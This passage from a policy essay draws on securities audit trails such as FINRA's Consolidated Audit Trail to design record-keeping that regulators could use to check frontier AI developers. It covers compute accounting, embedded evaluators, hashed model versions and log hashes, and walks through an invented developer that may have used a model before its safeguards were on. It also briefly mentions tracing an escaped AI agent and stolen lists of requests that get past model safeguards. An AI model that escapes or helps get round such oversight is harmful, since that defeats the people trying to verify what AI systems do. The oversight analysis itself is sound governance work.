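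An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues want public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that oversees the auditors. From level 3 up, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor.

### Reports from computing providers

A cloud provider can check how much computing a developer rented without relying on what the developer reports. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that providers keep records for regulators and help verify what customers do. They argued that providers can often distinguish large training runs from ordinary use of a model without reading the customer's data, based on information they already have.

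Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. In its records, it attributes 9 million to training a disclosed model and 4 million to running models for customers and staff. The remaining 1.4 million could have kept more than 1,900 chips busy all month. Those hours might reflect failed experiments, idle machines or an undisclosed training run, but an auditor would at least know to ask about them. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of comparison compute accounting, and warn that it is hard to do well.

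Providers' totals don't show whether a developer tested a model or left its safeguards on. A provider may own part of the developer or compete with it, and customers would want limits on what the provider could report about them. Developers that use their own data centers have no outside provider to keep a second record. Google already runs largely on its own data centers, and Anthropic's October roadmap refers to its own growing data center construction.

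### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would place evaluators inside AI laboratories. Anthropic says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such access, who would pay for it and how evaluators would stay independent.

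Embedded evaluators could ask for a test log on the day of the test and talk to the engineer who ran it. By the time of an annual review, the log might no longer exist or the engineer might have left. Embedded evaluators could also track the developer's internal use of its models, of which outsiders have almost no records.

An evaluator who works beside a developer's team for months may come to share its assumptions, and a developer that can end the arrangement can put pressure on the evaluator. The arrangement would also give more people access to valuable secrets. Confidentiality rules would have to protect those secrets without stopping an evaluator from telling a regulator about a broken commitment, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which information the evaluator could report.

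## What the Consolidated Audit Trail implies for records of AI development

Evaluators inside an AI developer would still need records to examine. In 2026 several people and companies proposed an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. They mostly borrowed FINRA's legal structure and said little about the order and trade records its work depends on.

### Proposals modeled on FINRA

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress require the leading developers to join a self-regulatory organization, which would write binding safety rules under a government agency's supervision. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar design in June. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, called in July for an industry-funded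 body that would test models for up to 30 days before release.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The administration was still considering the plan in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). A year earlier, the Examiner had published an attack on self-regulatory organizations as opaque and unaccountable.

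Most of these proposals focus on testing models. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that they do not specify who would check compliance. Thomas wants examiners to audit developers' practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including for models that only the developer's staff use. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that accredited evaluators could audit whether developers followed required risk-management practices.

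Google's version is narrower. Auditors would see predefined sets of documents, such as model cards (a developer's summaries of its models), and would report confidentially. An auditor who had only a model card couldn't check the developer's account of its tests against the logs.

The lessons below are inferences from the securities record. Thomas and Hassabis do not discuss the CAT. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), a proposal for reporting AI incidents in finance, lists Rule 613 among its references but deals with a different problem. None of these authors has endorsed the lessons.

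### Requests or standing reports

Blue sheet requests work best when a public event, such as a takeover, shows investigators where to look. When a developer's staff quietly start using an untested model, no such event occurs. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that managing the risks of frontier AI requires up-to-date information, much of which developers hold, and that developers should report it to government and others.

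Experience with securities markets supports having AI developers regularly report a few basic events and giving examiners the power to request details. Regular reports also make gaps easier to notice. If a developer reports no new model versions for two months while renting as much computing power as before, an examiner has reason to ask why.

The volume of these reports could be very small. If a dozen developers each reported 1,000 events a month, they would produce 144,000 records a year, about a billionth of what the CAT took in during 2024. The volume would grow enormously if developers also had to report every action of every AI agent, so the decision whether to require this would largely determine the cost.

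Some records of AI development should reach regulators sooner than trading records do. Linked trading data that arrive after six trading days can still support a spoofing case, and a court can order the trader to pay. Thomas argues that catastrophic harm from AI may be irreversible, so regulators have to act beforehand. A developer should therefore report the approval of a dangerous model before anyone uses it, even if other reports can wait a week.

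### A second reporter

Two-sided reporting is worth having where another organization took part in the event. A cloud provider can confirm that a training run took place, and an outside evaluator can confirm its own test. Brokers have complained about duplicate CAT reports, so it may be better to ask the provider only for a shared job number, the times and the number of chips, rather than a second description of the run.

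Many important events in AI development resemble an order that a broker cancels before sending it on, because they involve no second party. Nobody outside the company sees an internal test, an approval or staff switching on a safeguard.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. This would be a partial remedy. The team could catch honest mistakes, but its members would work for the developer, and brokers' own checks on their blue sheets missed errors for ten years or more. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, whose memories may be the only independent record of some events.

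### Identifiers and clocks

Deciding on identifiers before collection begins is about as well supported as any lesson from the history of securities surveillance. FINRA could convert exchanges' data, but it could not restore an order number that nobody had recorded.

For AI, the most important identifier is the model version. A developer could hash the file of weights and use the result as the version number. Changing even one weight would change the number, so staff could not accidentally attach old test results to a new model. Someone could still do so on purpose by recording the new model under the old file's hash.

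A harmless change, such as converting a model to a more compact format to cut running costs, would also produce a new number. Each new version should therefore come with its parent's number and a note of what changed. An examiner could then decide whether the parent's test results still apply.

Synchronizing clocks is a smaller problem, because the main events are usually hours or days apart. Clocks that agree to the second would be enough for most purposes, though investigators tracing an escaped agent would want finer times. Everyone should also use the same time zone, because an approval at 5 p.m. on March 13 in California falls on March 14 in London.

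Agreeing on definitions may take longer than agreeing on identifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Choosing events that a computer can record helps. For example, "the first request to the model from anyone outside the evaluation team" is easier to apply than "the first significant internal use".

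### Where the raw records stay

After years of argument, the CAT ended up holding customer codes while brokers keep the names. A similar split would suit AI development, with an outside body holding a short index of events and developers keeping the underlying logs, test results and messages.

Security is the main reason. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. They expect a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A stolen index would reveal when companies trained and tested their models. That information is commercially sensitive but much less dangerous than the tests themselves.

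If developers keep the logs, they can alter or delete them. To make this detectable, each developer could send the outside body a hash of each day's log. If an examiner asked in October for the March 7 log, the body could hash the copy it received and compare the result with the original hash. Like Anthropic's signed logs, the hashes would reveal later changes but not events that were never logged.

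The rules would also have to set how long developers must keep the logs. Tying this period to the deadline for authorities to bring a case would avoid the mismatch between the two that the CAT now has.

Requests also reveal to the firm what interests the regulator, a drawback familiar from the CAT. Because there are only a dozen developers, examiners could routinely ask each one for the logs of several randomly chosen days, so that a request prompted by suspicion would look like any other.

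### Operator and budget

FINRA concludes from the CAT that whoever chooses the design should also be responsible for its cost. It warned in 2010 that making continual changes through a joint plan would be difficult and inefficient. It says that by 2026, as few as two exchange groups could veto key decisions. FINRA has its own interest here, but the long delays and repeated disputes over fees support its argument.

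An AI body run jointly by developers could have the same trouble. In April, Thomas proposed giving each member company a board seat. By July, Thomas preferred having the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, with independent governors in the majority, partly so that no company could push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. The CAT's experience with one vote per exchange favors the later design.

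Experience with securities markets is weaker evidence for choosing any particular operator. The SROs managed the CAT badly together, but nobody knows whether the SEC would do better, because it has not yet run the system. A contractor can operate the database, as FINRA CAT does, if someone else has settled the specifications first.

A government agency might lack staff. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this concern about a proposal for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A staff shortage matters less for records, because they remain available if the agency has no time to read them at first.

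FINRA wants Congress to pay for the CAT through the SEC's budget, but Thomas considers appropriations too unstable to fund an AI body. Thomas would instead charge computing providers a percentage of spending on computing, within limits set by law, and expects them to pass the cost on to customers. A 0.02% charge on $100 billion of computing spending would raise $20 million a year, enough for 20 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each.

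Thomas's plan is at least open about who would end up paying, unlike the CAT funding model that a court rejected in 2025. The charge would also make the body less dependent on any one developer, though some large providers, such as Google, also develop models. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry funding for the standards, but allow it for shared testing tools.

The SEC approved a spending cap for the CAT in early 2026. As a further precaution, a body that checks AI developers could have a cap from the start, before its users get used to expensive features.

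### One model, from training to first use

In an invented example, Developer M promises that its staff will not use any model above a certain capability threshold until safeguards are in place. The promise exempts the evaluation team, because nobody can test a model without running it. M rents its chips from a cloud provider and files these reports in 2027:

| Date | Event | Record | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
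| February 2 to March 4 | Training run on 40,000 chips | T-12 | Provider's job C-501 |
| March 4 | New model version | V-8F2C | T-12 |
| March 6 to 9 | Evaluation puts the model above the threshold | E-31 | V-8F2C, C-502 |
| March 12 | Staff switch on access limits and monitoring | S-7 | V-8F2C |
| March 13 | Safety officer approves internal use | A-9 | V-8F2C, E-31, S-7 |
| March 14 | First request from outside the evaluation team | U-1 | V-8F2C, A-9, C-504 |

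A simple program can check that every record in this chain refers to the same version, that the approval cites both a test and a safeguard, and that the first use comes after all the other records. If U-1 referred to a different version, the chain would break, much as a missing hyphen breaks an order's history in the CAT.

The cloud provider separately reports the jobs that ran on M's account:

| Job | Dates | Chips | Chip-hours | Matching record from M |
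|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-501 | February 2 to March 4 | 40,000 | 28,800,000 | T-12 |
| C-502 | March 6 to 9 | 400 | 28,800 | E-31 |
| C-503 | March 7 to 12 | 600 | 72,000 | None |
| C-504 | From March 14 | 2,000 | Still running | U-1 |

Job C-503 has no match. The provider does not know what ran on those 600 chips, so the mismatch proves nothing by itself. The job might have been an experiment with a small, harmless model, or M's engineers might have been using the new model to write code for five days before the safeguards were on. The examiner now knows which logs to request to find out.

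The job numbers make this possible. If the provider reported only a total for the period, the missing 72,000 chip-hours would be about 0.25% of it, and an auditor would probably attribute them to idle or faulty machines. The same could happen if M rented the whole cluster for a year and scheduled its own jobs, because the provider might then see only one long rental.

If the engineers had instead sent their requests to the 400 chips M had reserved for the evaluation, job C-502 would match E-31 exactly and the comparison would reveal nothing. Only M's own request logs, or an employee, could show that people outside the evaluation team had used the model on March 7. The comparison would also miss early use in M's own data center, and monitoring that staff switched off again on March 15.

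A poor evaluation could do even more damage. If E-31 had wrongly put the model below the threshold, the promise would not have applied, and M could have skipped the safeguards with every record still in order.

### Where the comparison fails

A trade of 1,000 shares at $20.00 means the same thing to both firms that report it, but the result of a safety test depends much more on the method. Suppose the threshold is success on 25% of a set of hacking tasks. One team gives the model an hour for each task, and it succeeds on 18%. Another gives it ten hours, and it succeeds on 40%. Both teams can keep perfect records and still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

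Nguyen and colleagues say that the science of such assessments isn't settled, and that a certificate issued at one moment soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. They recommend certifying developers' processes and monitoring continuously instead. Records fit that approach fairly well. The nearest parallel in securities is best execution, where an examiner with complete data still has to judge whether the broker acted sensibly.

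There are also far fewer AI developers than brokers. FINRA searches for patterns among more than 3,000 brokers, yet it had too few known examples of some kinds of manipulation to train its models on them. A dozen developers would not produce enough violations to train such a model. Thomas thinks the small number would help because examiners could watch each company closely, whereas the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But each AI company would have far more political influence than a typical broker, and a supervisor might hesitate to suspend its main product.

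Replacing names with codes would protect AI developers less than it protects investors. A CAT customer code could belong to any of millions of people, but if only three companies can afford a training run on 40,000 chips, anyone who reads the index can guess whose run it was.

Records of AI development also contain more dangerous information than trading records. A stolen trading history mostly harms the person who made the trades, but a thief could use a list of requests that get past a model's safeguards against the public. Nguyen and colleagues want the levels of disclosure settled before the first sensitive finding. Ratings would be public, findings would go to the developer in confidence, and details of capabilities would be classified.

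Finally, unlike a broker, who cannot rewrite the rule against trading ahead of customers, an AI developer can usually change its own safety framework. If M weakened its promise on March 6, its engineers would not have broken any commitment by using the model on March 7. Each approval should therefore cite the version of the framework in force, and the outside body should keep dated copies of every version. The tests will change too. Hassabis suggests updating them about every quarter at first, so results from March and September may not be comparable.

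### A large database now, or later?

The CAT's history is the best argument against a large shared database. It took 12 years to complete after the SEC ordered it, and cost several times the forecast. At that pace, an AI database ordered at the end of 2026 would be ready in late 2038, long after its design had become obsolete.

Costs would also be hard to predict. According to the SEC, the median daily number of options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. A database of AI agents' logs might grow similarly, since developers can start thousands of new agents in minutes.

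The database would also have to withstand attacks. PLANADVISER's *Financial Regulators Consider Responses to Advanced AI Threats* reported that concerns about the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI models reached the SEC and other US financial authorities in the same month that the SEC opened its review of the CAT. A central store of every developer's secrets would attract more capable attackers than a store of share trades, and those attackers could use advanced AI models themselves.

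The best argument against waiting is that nobody can recover a record that was not kept. The SEC could standardize blue sheets cheaply in 2001 because brokers already had to keep the information. If a developer deletes the logs of a test in 2027, regulators cannot use a law passed in 2030 to find out what the model did.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because lawmakers could require developers to keep records without creating a shared database or first defining a reportable incident. They could have developers start keeping logs, old model versions and approval records now, and decide later what to collect. Developers would have to pay for storage and protect old weights from theft, but they already have to protect their current weights.

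### A small first version

| | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | About a dozen developers and their cloud providers | Also outside evaluators, operators of private data centers and large customers |
| What they report | The six kinds of event in the example, job totals and hashes of daily logs | Detailed logs of training, tests, safeguards and internal use |
| Where the logs are | With the developers, for a fixed period | In a central database, or open to examiners at all times |
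| What it could catch | Missing or late steps, wrong versions, undeclared computing jobs | Also safeguards switched off, and early use hidden inside a declared job |
| What it could still miss | Most false entries, and events that left no log | Poor judgment, and tampering before the data are recorded |
| Time to build | Perhaps a year once the specifications are final | Several years |
| Main risk | Companies fill in the forms and little else changes | Theft, rising costs and obsolete requirements |

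Experience with securities reporting favors starting with the small version. Brokers began reporting to the CAT successfully only after the SEC split the work into phases, with the simpler orders first. Starting small would also show what examiners need. The body could then require standing reports of any kind of log that examiners had to request in most of their inquiries, and drop any field they never used.

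Thomas suggests a membership threshold that covers any developer with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a level that only a handful of models on the market reach. The same threshold could decide who reports. A company could stay below it by training a similarly capable model with less computing, so Thomas wants the supervisor to eventually replace it with a test of capability.

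A small system can also become an excuse for not building a better one. Regulators relied on separate audit trails for years after their gaps were known, and the SEC has extended one CAT exemption five times. A law could guard against this by requiring the body to publish, perhaps within two years of the first reports, how many violations the index helped it find and how many it learned of in other ways. If it learned of most violations from whistleblowers or victims, the small system would be missing too much.
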